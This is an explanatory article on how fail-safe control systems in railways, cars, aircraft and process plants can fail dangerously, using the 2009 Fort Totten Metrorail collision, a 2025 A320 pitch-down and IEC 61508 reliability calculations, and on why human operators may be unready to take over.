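# How fail-safe control systems fail dangerously, and why human operators may be unready to take over

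## What does "fail-safe" mean, and what is left for the human operator?

A fail-safe system is designed to enter a harmless state when part of it breaks. If the cable that works an old railway signal snaps, the signal arm returns to "stop" and the trains wait, which delays the passengers but keeps them safe. The idea took shape in railway signalling in the late nineteenth century, according to *Fail-safe Systems*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, and it has since spread to aircraft, nuclear reactors, factories and cars.

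Most of these systems also have a human operator, such as a signaller, plant operator, pilot or driver. Once a machine does the routine work, the operator's job shrinks to watching it and stepping in when it cannot handle a situation. Safety then depends on the machine failing as its designers intended, and on the operator being ready to take over when it does not.

### Faults, failures and safe states

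Engineers distinguish between what is wrong with a machine and the moment it stops doing its job. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, set out a widely used vocabulary of faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

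Anti-lock brakes, for example, ease the pressure on a wheel that is about to lock. A corroded wheel sensor is a fault, and the wrong speed it sends to the brake computer is an error. If the computer then eases the brake on a wheel that was gripping, the driver gets less braking than she asked for, which is a failure. This sequence often stops before a failure occurs. A fault can lie dormant for years because nothing activates it, and many errors never affect anything outside the system.

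Some engineers use "failure" more narrowly. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the control engineers' federation IFAC, reserves the word for a permanent interruption. The wider sense is more useful for safety, since a signal that wrongly shows green for ten seconds may cause a collision.

Reliability and safety are also different properties. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A signal that drops to red every week because of a blown fuse is unreliable but safe. In her MIT lecture notes, *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, Leveson (2006) gives the example of a nuclear weapon, whose safety depends on its not working. Adding spare components is the usual way to improve reliability, but it does not guarantee that a failure will have a safe outcome.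 Leveson adds that spare components make a system more likely to operate when nobody wants it to, and that they can create false confidence, for which she cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The safe state is the condition that a system should enter when it fails. For a railway signal, it is red. Engineers control the signal with a relay, an electrically operated switch that must receive current for the signal to show green. If a wire breaks or the battery goes flat, the current stops and the relay switches the signal to red.

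Definitions differ on how safe a safe state has to be. *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, the US federal rules for automatic train control, defines it as a state that cannot cause death, injury, occupational illness or damage to equipment when the system fails. Avižienis and colleagues set a weaker requirement: a system is fail-safe if its failures are all minor "to an acceptable extent", where a minor failure does harm about as great as the benefit of the service. Under this definition, "fail-safe" is a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide what is acceptable.

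Train air brakes are a textbook example of a fail-safe device. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a hose splits or a carriage comes loose, the pressure falls and the brakes come on.

A fail-silent component switches itself off when it fails, so that it cannot disturb anything else. Anti-lock brakes work this way. As Isermann, in *Towards Drive-by-Wire Automobiles*, explains, a failure in the electronics sends the valves back to a position in which pressure from the pedal reaches the wheels directly, and the driver is left with ordinary brakes. (A silent failure is something else: automation goes wrong and gives no warning.)

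Fail-operational systems, such as an airliner's flight controls, keep working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. Isermann describes the Airbus A330 and A340 as having three independent hydraulic systems and five flight-control computers, which use two kinds of processor and separately written software.

The number of copies determines whether a system can keep running after a fault. If two computers do the same calculation and their answers differ, the comparison reveals a fault but not which computer has it. The system can then only shut down, which is good enough for anti-lock brakes. With three computers, a majority vote can overrule the faulty one and the system keeps running. In general, an odd number *n* of voting units can tolerate (*n* − 1)/2 faulty ones, so three units tolerate one fault and five tolerate two, provided that no single cause disables several together.

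Car engineers do not use these terms consistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that publications on automated driving mostly use "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" without defining them, and that existing definitions are partly ambiguous.

### Three assumptions behind every fail-safe design

A fail-safe design protects people only if three conditions are met, and any of them may not be. The designers must have foreseen that kind of failure. The failure must either trigger the safeguard itself or be detected by something that triggers it. The safe state must actually be safe in the circumstances at the time.

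Engineers cannot design against every conceivable failure. Avižienis and colleagues describe a specification that names the classes of fault to expect and the environment in which the system will run. They also point out that the specification can itself be faulty, because its writers left out a class of fault or misdescribed the environment. The IEEE overview first says that any component failure will lead to a safe state, but when it later describes a standard for autonomous systems, it limits this claim to faults "within the intended fault model". The signal relay, for example, protects against a broken wire but not against a stray wire that feeds it current and holds the signal at green, which railway engineers call a wrong-side failure.

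Safeguards can be passive or active, and only active ones have to detect the hazard. In Leveson's account, a passive safeguard keeps people safe by its presence alone and relies on physical principles. Examples are the air brake and the control rods that hang from electromagnets above some nuclear reactors and drop into the core when the power fails. An active safeguard needs something to detect the hazard and then something to correct it, as when a gas detector triggers a valve. Isermann makes a similar distinction based on power supply, calling a fail-safe component passive if it can reach its safe state without external power and active if it can't.

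Passive safeguards are better where possible, but they restrict the designer and often cannot be used. For example, no spring or weight can make a car stop for a pedestrian.

Safety then depends on detection, and detectors can fail in two ways. They can raise a false alarm, or they can miss a real loss of function. A missed loss is more dangerous because nobody knows to act. Leveson advises that if a system cannot fall passively into a safe state, its detectors must have "ultra-high reliability". Engineers can test a sensor by adding one device that simulates the hazard from time to time and another that checks whether the sensor responds, but she notes that each addition makes the whole setup more complicated and so less likely to work when needed.

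US rail regulators accept that some failures will stay hidden. *49 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 236* requires equipment to detect any credible single failure that could cause a hazard, and to reach a known safe state before it falsely activates anything. If a failure gives no sign and would become dangerous only in combination with a second, the equipment must detect the second.

The remaining assumption is about the machine's surroundings. Leveson says that a protection system needs a safe state to exist, and enough time to reach it between the detection of a hazard and the accident. She adds that a process may have several safe states, depending on conditions. Isermann defines the safe state of a car as usually standstill or low speed "at a non hazardous place". The place matters because a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway is unsafe, even though it is in the same mechanical state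 as a car stopped in a lay-by.

### What the operator is for

In many automated systems, the last safe state is manual control by a person. Isermann writes that for car components, this is usually a mechanical or hydraulic linkage through which the driver acts directly. Aircraft with four flight-control computers can typically lose two and keep flying normally. After a third failure, the pilot flies manually.

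The operator's job in such a system is to watch, diagnose and take over. Watching means comparing what the machine is doing with what it should be doing. Diagnosing means working out, for example, whether a strange reading comes from a broken gauge or a process that is really overheating. Taking over means doing the right thing by hand, in time, in a situation the automation has just failed to handle.

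Leveson recommends that instruments have their limits marked and that protection systems report what they have done. She says warnings should not sound for too long or too often, because people stop noticing them, and a panic button should be within reach. She also warns that operators may not have time in an emergency to assess the situation, diagnose it, choose an action and carry it out, so they need procedures they have already practised. This engineering guidance draws on past accidents and does not measure how often operators succeed.

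By Leveson's definition, a human backup is an active safeguard, which works only if somebody detects the hazard and corrects it. Detection here depends on a person's attention. The argument for keeping a human backup anyway is that people can sometimes deal with failures nobody anticipated. But Avižienis and colleagues classify some well-meant attempts to overcome an unforeseen situation as faults, and observe that such decisions often look like faults only after the system has misbehaved. An operator who improvises successfully and one who makes things worse may have reasoned in much the same way.

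Whether a design is fail-safe can therefore depend on what the operator is doing. Schmid (2021), in a University of Stuttgart thesis, makes this point about cars. If a control system switches itself off while the driver is watching the road, the driver can take over. Once the driver no longer has to monitor the traffic constantly, switching off does not lead to a safe state, even if the electronics are identical, and the car needs fail-operational controls.

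### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, the standards body for vehicle engineers, sets out a six-level scale for cars to describe this division of labour in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
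| 1: Driver assistance | Driver, with the car doing one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver, at any moment |
| 3: Conditional automation | Car, within set limits | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4: High automation | Car, within set limits | Car | Car |
| 5: Full automation | Car, anywhere | Car | Car |

The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that anyone who is supposed to be paying attention is still driving, whatever the car is doing with the wheel and pedals. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* specifies that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", so the absence of a warning at Level 2 does not show that nothing is wrong.

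At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, a role the standard calls the fallback-ready user. The border with Level 4 is a little blurred because the 2021 revision allows some automated fallback at Level 3, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*. A Level 4 car must bring itself to a stable stop, called its minimal risk condition, without help.

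The levels describe roles, so "Level 2" specifies what the driver should be doing, whether or not she does it. For example, SAE International says that a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". A level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so the same car may run at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards any level because it acts only for a moment.

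Carmakers are retreating from Level 3. In *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), S&P Global reported in April that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and said it expected Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading instead. S&P Global attributes the shift to high costs, weak demand, slow regulation and liability, which falls on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards but on the driver at Level 2. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar example of Level 4, and Božović (2026) uses them in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. In private cars, though, the growth is in systems that control steering and speed while the driver supervises continuously.

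In such an arrangement, the machine may not fail safely, and the person may not be ready to make up for it. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, describes two crashes in which both happened. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E, steering itself at about 75 mph on a Texas motorway at night, hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E, travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The records show no braking or steering by the car or the driver before either impact.

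The Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed, and the investigators did not blame a broken part. The Texas driver had been distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. In both cases, another driver just ahead of the Ford had seen the stationary vehicle and swerved around it, although in Philadelphia that driver then lost control and hit the barriers.

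## How can a fail-safe device fail in the dangerous direction?

A signal relay needs current to show green, so most electrical faults turn the signal red. The design makes green, the dangerous indication, depend on a current that rarely flows by accident.

A signal can still show green with a train in the section ahead if the insulation on two neighbouring wires wears through and they touch. Current from one circuit can then flow into the other and hold the relay up. The relay itself is working correctly, because it responds to current from any source.

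Engineers reduce this risk with double switching. In a simple circuit, one wire runs from the battery through a set of contacts to the relay, and a second wire runs straight back. The contacts open whenever green would be unsafe. If a stray live wire touches the circuit between the contacts and the relay, its current bypasses the contacts and returns to the battery along the second wire. Double switching adds a second set of contacts to the return wire, and both sets open together. Current from a single stray connection then has no complete path, so the relay can be raised falsely only if there are two stray connections, one on each side.

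Double switching can still fail. The first stray connection may give no sign, so it can go unnoticed for years until a second joins it. A single event, such as a crushed cable, can also make both connections at once. Double switching protects only the wiring, so if the equipment that works the contacts registers an occupied track as empty, both sets of contacts close as designed and the signal turns green. A metro system in Washington, D.C. failed in roughly this way in 2009, without any stray wire.

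### How the Fort Totten track circuit lost a train

Shortly before 5 p.m. on 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. An automatic system dating from the early 1970s should have kept the trains apart, but it sent one towards the other. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how this happened.

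The system divided the line into about 3,000 electrically separate blocks and used track circuits to detect trains in them. For each block, a transmitter in a nearby equipment room fed a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails at one end. The signal travelled along the rails to the other end, then by cable to a receiver in the same room. If the signal had the right strength and code, the receiver energised a relay to indicate that the block was vacant. When a train entered the block, its wheels and axles connected the two rails and diverted (shunted) the signal. The receiver then got too little signal, the relay de-energised, and the system registered the block as occupied.

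A dead transmitter or a cut cable makes an empty block look occupied, so trains stop unnecessarily. The system fails dangerously only if the receiver picks up a signal it accepts as valid while a train is in the block.

At Fort Totten, that signal came from the transmitter's electronics. The power transistors in its amplifier were producing unwanted pulses, a form of parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack and a shared power supply. They occurred only while the transmitter was sending, so they started and stopped in step with the code. The receiver accepted them as the proper signal and energised the relay. Because the pulses never passed through the rails, no train could shunt them.

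The fault depended on the transmitter's power setting. In the investigators' tests, the circuit failed to detect trains at 55 per cent power but not at 30 or 60 per cent. The circuit had run at 30 per cent until five days before the accident, when a crew replaced one of its impedance bonds, which connect the electronics to the rails. The crew had to raise the power to 55 per cent for the relay to energise on an empty track. The new bond was sound, and the oscillation persisted when investigators disconnected it.

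From that morning, 17 June, the circuit, B2-304, failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. Another fail-safe feature prevented a collision for five days. The system sent speed commands through the rails, but only to blocks where it detected a train. If a train received no command, its permitted speed defaulted to 0 mph. Each undetected train therefore lost its command when it entered the B2-304 block, began to slow, and coasted into the next block, where the system detected it again and sent a normal speed command. The NTSB found no record of any operator reporting the interruption.

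Train 214 entered the block at about 25 mph, where the system allowed 45, because its operator was driving manually and had been slowing for a train ahead. When the speed command disappeared, the train stopped, as it was supposed to. The six-car train was about 450 feet long and came to rest entirely inside a 738-foot block that could not detect it. The safe default had left the train where the system could not protect it from the train behind.

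Train 112 was running automatically behind train 214. At 4:56:41, while train 214 was still partly in the previous block, train 112's permitted speed correctly dropped to zero and it stopped. Thirty-nine seconds later, train 214 was entirely inside the block where the system could not detect it. The system registered the track ahead as vacant and commanded 55 mph, so train 112 accelerated. The collision cut power to the track 48 seconds after that command. A curve and a fence had at first hidden the stopped train from train 112's operator. She applied the emergency brake, but the NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to stop once the train came into full view.

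The software that calculated speed commands used only each block's current reading, without comparing it with the one just before. A train could therefore stop being detected between stations without triggering any check in the collision-protection system.

Train 214's operator was breaking Metrorail's rules by driving manually. The NTSB did not treat this as the root cause of the accident, because the circuit was failing to detect trains in both manual and automatic mode, and congestion could have slowed an automatic train just as much.

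### A test that passed and alarms that disappeared

Technicians tested the circuit after the new bond went in. The usual test is to lay a 0.06-ohm resistor, or shunt, across the rails to imitate an axle and see whether the relay drops. A 1982 procedure called for a single shunt, ten feet inside the transmitter end.

After the accident, investigators placed shunts at three points on track circuit B2-304. The circuit detected the shunt near the transmitter, but it detected the one at the receiver end only intermittently and missed the one in the middle, even when they used a plain wire with almost no resistance. This may be because the oscillation depended on the amplifier's output, and a shunt close to the transmitter changes the load on the amplifier more than a shunt hundreds of feet away does. If so, the standard test, which placed a shunt near the transmitter, suppressed the fault it was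 meant to find. Trains entered the block at the receiver end, and train 214 stopped before it reached the stretch where the circuit might have detected it.

The leader of the installation crew said she had tested the circuit at three points. The NTSB doubted that she had tested it in the middle, because the circuit consistently failed there in the NTSB's own tests.

The crew noticed that the circuit was "bobbing", or flicking between vacant and occupied with no train present. They watched two trains pass and saw no problem, although the recorded data show that the circuit failed to detect the first. They reported the bobbing and went off duty. The maintenance desk opened a work order at 6:50 a.m., but nobody acted on it before the accident. A second team, which did not know about the order, arrived for a routine quarterly inspection. They placed one shunt near the transmitter, got the right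 response, and saw the circuit bob for a while and then settle. They left it in service because it had passed the test. The installation crew's supervisor told investigators that he would shut down a faulty circuit and deal with the consequences later, but that "the mentality now is move trains".

Another circuit near Fort Totten, B1-245, had been failing to detect trains since December 2007. According to a log entry from Christmas Eve that year, it did not respond with a train in the block. Over the next twenty months, technicians adjusted it, replaced its bonds, verified it several times, and took it out of service for two days. It kept failing to detect trains until they replaced the transmitter and receiver modules in August 2009.

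Computers at the control centre also raised about 5,000 alarms a week for blocks that read occupied when they seemed to be empty, and about 3,000 for blocks that read vacant when a train seemed to be there. Roughly 100 circuits accounted for most of the alarms. The transit agency classed both kinds as minor, so the computer acknowledged and deleted any alarm that no controller had acknowledged within 60 seconds.

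Another rule dealt with "ghost trains", the false images that bobbing circuits created on the controllers' screens more than 1,000 times a week. The software removed a train's image without sounding an alarm if every block under it read vacant for 30 seconds.

These rules made sense for false occupancies, which are a nuisance but safe. But a real train that drops out of detection can meet the same condition. The agency had adopted the rules because of thousands of harmless failures, and the rules also hid the dangerous ones. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to foresee the collision, partly because so many alarms would have desensitised them.

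### What the Rosslyn near-collisions had already revealed

Metrorail had experienced this failure four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, trains backed up in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations, and one stopped inside a 900-foot block that failed to detect it. The operator of the next train saw it, realised that his train was not slowing, and stopped it about 50 feet short. When the queue moved up, his train stopped in the same block and also went undetected. The operator behind him used the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet short.

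An engineer happened to hear about the braking while discussing a different fault. He and two colleagues examined the computer records and found that the circuit was failing to detect trains in the middle of the block. They suspected an electrical fault between two cables that ran side by side for about 3,100 feet. But when they cut a tie that held the cables together, the circuit began detecting trains again, so they could no longer test this. They replaced every component without establishing the cause.

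One engineer kept the old modules in his office and examined them with a spectrum analyser that only measured up to 100 kilohertz, too low to show the oscillation. When investigators had the same modules tested in 2009, they found oscillation similar to that at Fort Totten. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988, the earliest date for which records survived. That was more than 16 years before a train happened to stop in the wrong place with another close behind.

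The agency's engineers devised two good remedies. Within two weeks they issued a bulletin that required technicians to place a shunt in the middle of the block as well as near the transmitter. They also wrote software to search the records for impossible movements. If a block turned vacant less than three seconds after the train reached the next one, the circuit had probably stopped detecting the train, because even a four-car train could not clear a block that fast.

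Neither remedy became routine. The engineers recommended running the software once a month on three hours of peak traffic. Managers said this was happening, but a superintendent who asked for the documentation found none. A monthly run could easily have missed the fault at B2-304, which was five days old. Monthly runs would have had many more chances to expose the fault at B1-245, and that might have drawn attention to the equipment at Fort Totten.

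The new test should have caught the fault in B2-304. But the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the transit agency, reports that none of the five technicians and one supervisor interviewed knew about the 2005 bulletin, although all had worked there when it came out. The agency required staff to sign for bulletins but had no way of checking that they understood or followed them. The NTSB included both the failed modules and the failure to make the test standard practice in the probable cause. It also criticised the manufacturer for not supplying a maintenance plan that would detect spurious signals.

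The same omission appeared in 1980, when consultants drew up a fault tree for the agency, a diagram of the events that could lead to a train collision. The NTSB notes that the diagram did not evaluate possible failures of components in the train control system.

In late 2009, technicians tested 1,482 track circuits and found 82 in which oscillation was reaching the receiver. They judged it strong enough to need correction in eight, and reduced it by adjusting the power level. The NTSB considered the remaining oscillation an unacceptable risk and recommended removing that generation of modules. It also noted that the agency's new oscillation test did not have to be repeated at regular intervals, so an unsafe condition could again go undetected for some time.

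### When a computer sends the wrong command

At Fort Totten, a detector gave a false reading. A control computer can also fail by issuing a false command. A backup can take over if the computer goes silent, but a computer that miscalculates and keeps running may go on sending commands in the correct format, and the machinery will carry them out. To make such a computer fail-silent, a designer has to add something that catches the error before the command takes effect.

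On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly pitched down. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but the movement slightly injured 18 passengers and four flight attendants, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigators.

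Suspicion fell on the elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) explains that one of the two ELACs controls these surfaces while the other monitors it and stands ready to take over. This arrangement limits how long a wrong command can last, but the seconds before the other computer took over were long enough to throw people and a service cart against the ceiling.

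On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) that its investigation had found that one type of ELAC, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could put more stress on the aircraft than its structure could bear. The same day, regulators required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, although airlines could fly an empty aircraft to a place where the work could be done.

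About 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed attention, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). For many of them, the fix was to reverse a recent software update, which took a few hours at most. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 US-registered aircraft, but the agency estimated that only about 550 might need the work, at three hours of labour each. Redundancy did not prevent this kind of weakness from appearing across the fleet, because thousands of aircraft carried the same software.

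The official findings on the cause are provisional. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued on 8 July, still prohibits the L104 version on the affected aircraft but calls its malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's preliminary report uses similar wording about the design of the ELAC software. The NTSB had not published a final report when New York magazine covered the case in August 2026.

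The leading explanation is a bit flip, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. In New York magazine's reconstruction, the particle was a neutron that a cosmic ray had knocked loose in the upper atmosphere, whereas Airbus's alert referred to solar flares. The altered value made the ELAC register a steep climb that was not happening, so it commanded the nose down. The other ELAC then took over, and the corrupted value disappeared from memory. Engineers found no physical damage in the computers, which fits a bit flip but does not prove one. The case for a bit flip rests largely on ruling out other causes.

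Lawyers for three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, the computer's manufacturer, dispute this account. They point out that the French investigators mentioned a switchover between the ELACs but not radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two explanations are compatible, however. The BEA notice says that the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", which describes what the computers were doing at the time, while a bit flip would be a reason for it. It is unclear whether the wrong command prompted the switchover or the switchover helped produce the wrong command.

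New software could make a computer more vulnerable to particles, because software can be part of the protection against them. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that designers of aircraft computers assume that bits will flip. The main defence is a majority vote among redundant computers, or channels, but software can add another layer. The landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, which Daniels helped to write, kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two.

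Both defences depend on choices programmers make for each function. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect the data that function used. He says this is a guess, because Airbus has released no further details. If he is right, an error that earlier software would have caught could reach the elevator after the update, even though the hardware was no more exposed to radiation than before.

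A computer can also give the wrong output without malfunctioning, if its input is wrong. In 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. As New York magazine recounts, an automatic system responded by pushing the nose down. This response was meant to prevent a stall, but because the reading was false, it endangered the aircraft. The pilots fought the system until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

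### A classification of the mechanisms

In these cases, a fail-safe device can endanger people directly when a false signal imitates a real one or the device gives a wrong output. A hidden fault, an inadequate test or an ignored warning then lets the danger persist. At Fort Totten, the false signal would have done much less harm if the test had included the middle of the block, or if somebody had taken the bobbing circuit out of service.

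| Mechanism | How it defeats the design | Example | What can counter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated signal | Something other than the proper source produces the "all clear" | Oscillation that a receiver accepts as a vacant track | Checking the reading against independent evidence, such as a train's recent movements |
| Hidden fault | A failure gives no sign until another event makes it matter | The Rosslyn circuit, which lost trains for years | Continuous monitoring and regular searches of the records |
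| Inadequate test | The device passes under test conditions and fails in use | One shunt, close to the transmitter | Testing across the positions and settings that occur in service |
| Ignored warning | A sign of trouble appears and nobody acts on it | Alarms that the computer deleted after 60 seconds | Fewer false alarms, and a rule for taking suspect equipment out of service |
| Wrong output | A running computer sends a valid-looking but harmful command | The A320's nose-down command | Cross-checking commands before they take effect |

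## How do engineers estimate the risk of a dangerous failure, and what do the figures leave out?

Engineers cannot remove every dangerous failure, so they estimate how likely one is and compare the estimate with a target. In much of industry, they follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, or IEC 61511, its version for chemical plants and refineries.

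When a tank is filled with petrol from a pipeline, ordinary controls stop the flow once the tank is full. If they fail, a separate safety device, consisting of a level sensor and a valve, should shut the pipeline. This device does nothing for years and then has to work immediately.

The standard calls a failure safe if it makes the device shut the pipeline unnecessarily, and dangerous if it stops the device from shutting the pipeline at all. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* lists four classes, because failures of either kind may be detected or undetected. The loss of a sensor's signal is a dangerous failure, but an automatic self-check can reveal it and a crew can repair it within hours. The calculation is mostly about dangerous failures that go undetected, such as a valve that has rusted open, because they can leave the tank unprotected for months.

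The result is an average probability of failure on demand, or the chance that the device will not work when the tank is about to overflow. The standard divides these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from the cross-industry group The 61508 Association, sets them out as follows.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the risk falls |
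|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands are for devices that rarely have to act. For systems that run continuously, such as a car's steering, the standard instead limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. Each level also includes requirements for how a company designs and maintains the system, so meeting the numerical limit is not enough to reach that level.

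### One device with a yearly test

Suppose the device suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every 114 years. This rate is realistic because the 61508 Association uses half that rate for a pressure sensor and about twice that rate for a valve assembly. A crew tests the device every T hours and repairs any fault it finds. Here, T is 8,760 hours (one year).

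Immediately after a test, the device is working. The probability that it has failed *t* hours later is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The probability therefore climbs in almost a straight line, from zero after one test to λT just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

λT/2 = (10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 0.0044

That is SIL 2. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of Norwegian university lecture slides, Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the same figure is the fraction of time the device is out of action, here about 38 hours a year. This is an average over many uneventful years and a rare bad one, in which the device is typically useless for six months before anybody finds out. Testing twice as often would halve the figure.

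### Two devices and the causes they share

Suppose the company fits a second, identical device, and either one can shut the pipeline. The tank is then unprotected only if both fail. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed after *t* hours is (λ*t*)². The average of this probability between tests is (λT)²/3, or about 0.000026, which is in the range for SIL 4, the highest level.

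Squaring 0.0044 gives 0.000019, which is too low. The crew tests both devices on the same day, so the chance that each has already failed is highest at the same time, towards the end of the interval between tests.

But the two devices may not fail independently. A technician can miscalibrate both in one visit, or the same dirty fuel can jam both valves. The usual way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of the failures disables both devices together. The calculation treats these common-cause failures as a single extra device with a failure rate of βλ:

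((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If β is 5 per cent, the two terms are 0.000023 and 0.000219, and the total is about 0.00024. That is nine times the figure for independent devices, and the pair drops to SIL 3. Common causes account for 90 per cent of the total. In this simple model, a third identical device would reduce the total only to 0.00022, because a common cause that disables two devices also disables the third. Using a different make of valve, or sending a different technician, would probably reduce it more.

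The estimate therefore depends heavily on β, which is hard to determine. According to the 61508 Association, engineers typically use the most cautious value without properly evaluating their own system.

### Faults that the test cannot find

The formula λT/2 also assumes that every test finds every fault. The shunt test at Fort Totten missed a fault because technicians placed the shunt where the circuit still worked.

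Suppose the yearly test of the single device finds 80 per cent of its dangerous faults, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the device after ten years. The average becomes 0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.044, or about 0.012. The device falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1, and the faults that the test misses account for over two-thirds of the average.

The 61508 Association works through the same effect in a complete shutdown system with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. With perfect tests, the system reduces the risk by a factor of 777. Allowing more carefully for common causes of failure among the sensors and input modules lowers this to 717, and assuming realistic tests lowers it to 295. Much of the loss comes from the valves, because their test does not check for internal leaks, which make up 15 per cent of valve failures. All three results are in the SIL 2 band,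 so the level alone would not show that the system provides less than half the protection first calculated.

Repairs can matter even more. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of devices with the failure rate and test interval used here. If the crew disconnects both devices for a month whenever it finds a fault, and the plant keeps running, this adds about 0.0015 to the average, more than fifty times the 0.000026 from hidden faults.

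### Errors in the design and the software

These formulas describe parts that break at random times, but a programming error is present from the first day, and a replacement unit with the same software has the same error. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the average probability in IEC 61508 is mainly a hardware measure, built around tests and repair times. Some engineers add a term for design errors, though someone still has to estimate its size. The PDS method from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, explicitly includes such a term, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2016), a French technical reference work.

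One defence is to have separate teams write the same program and then compare the outputs, as Airbus did for its flight-control computers. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This protects against errors that only one team makes, but if both teams make the same error, the programs agree on the wrong answer and the signal can stay green.

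*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked without discussing the project, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

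Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

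About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the one written by the most experienced real-time programmer.

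The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the technique disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that an estimate that assumes independence will be too optimistic, though several versions may still be better than one. For software, multiplying two risks together is therefore not enough to justify a figure like 0.000026.

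In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli argue that statistical tests cannot establish very low failure rates for life-critical software, either for one program or for several running together. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a team would have to run it for roughly a billion hours, or 114,000 years on one computer.

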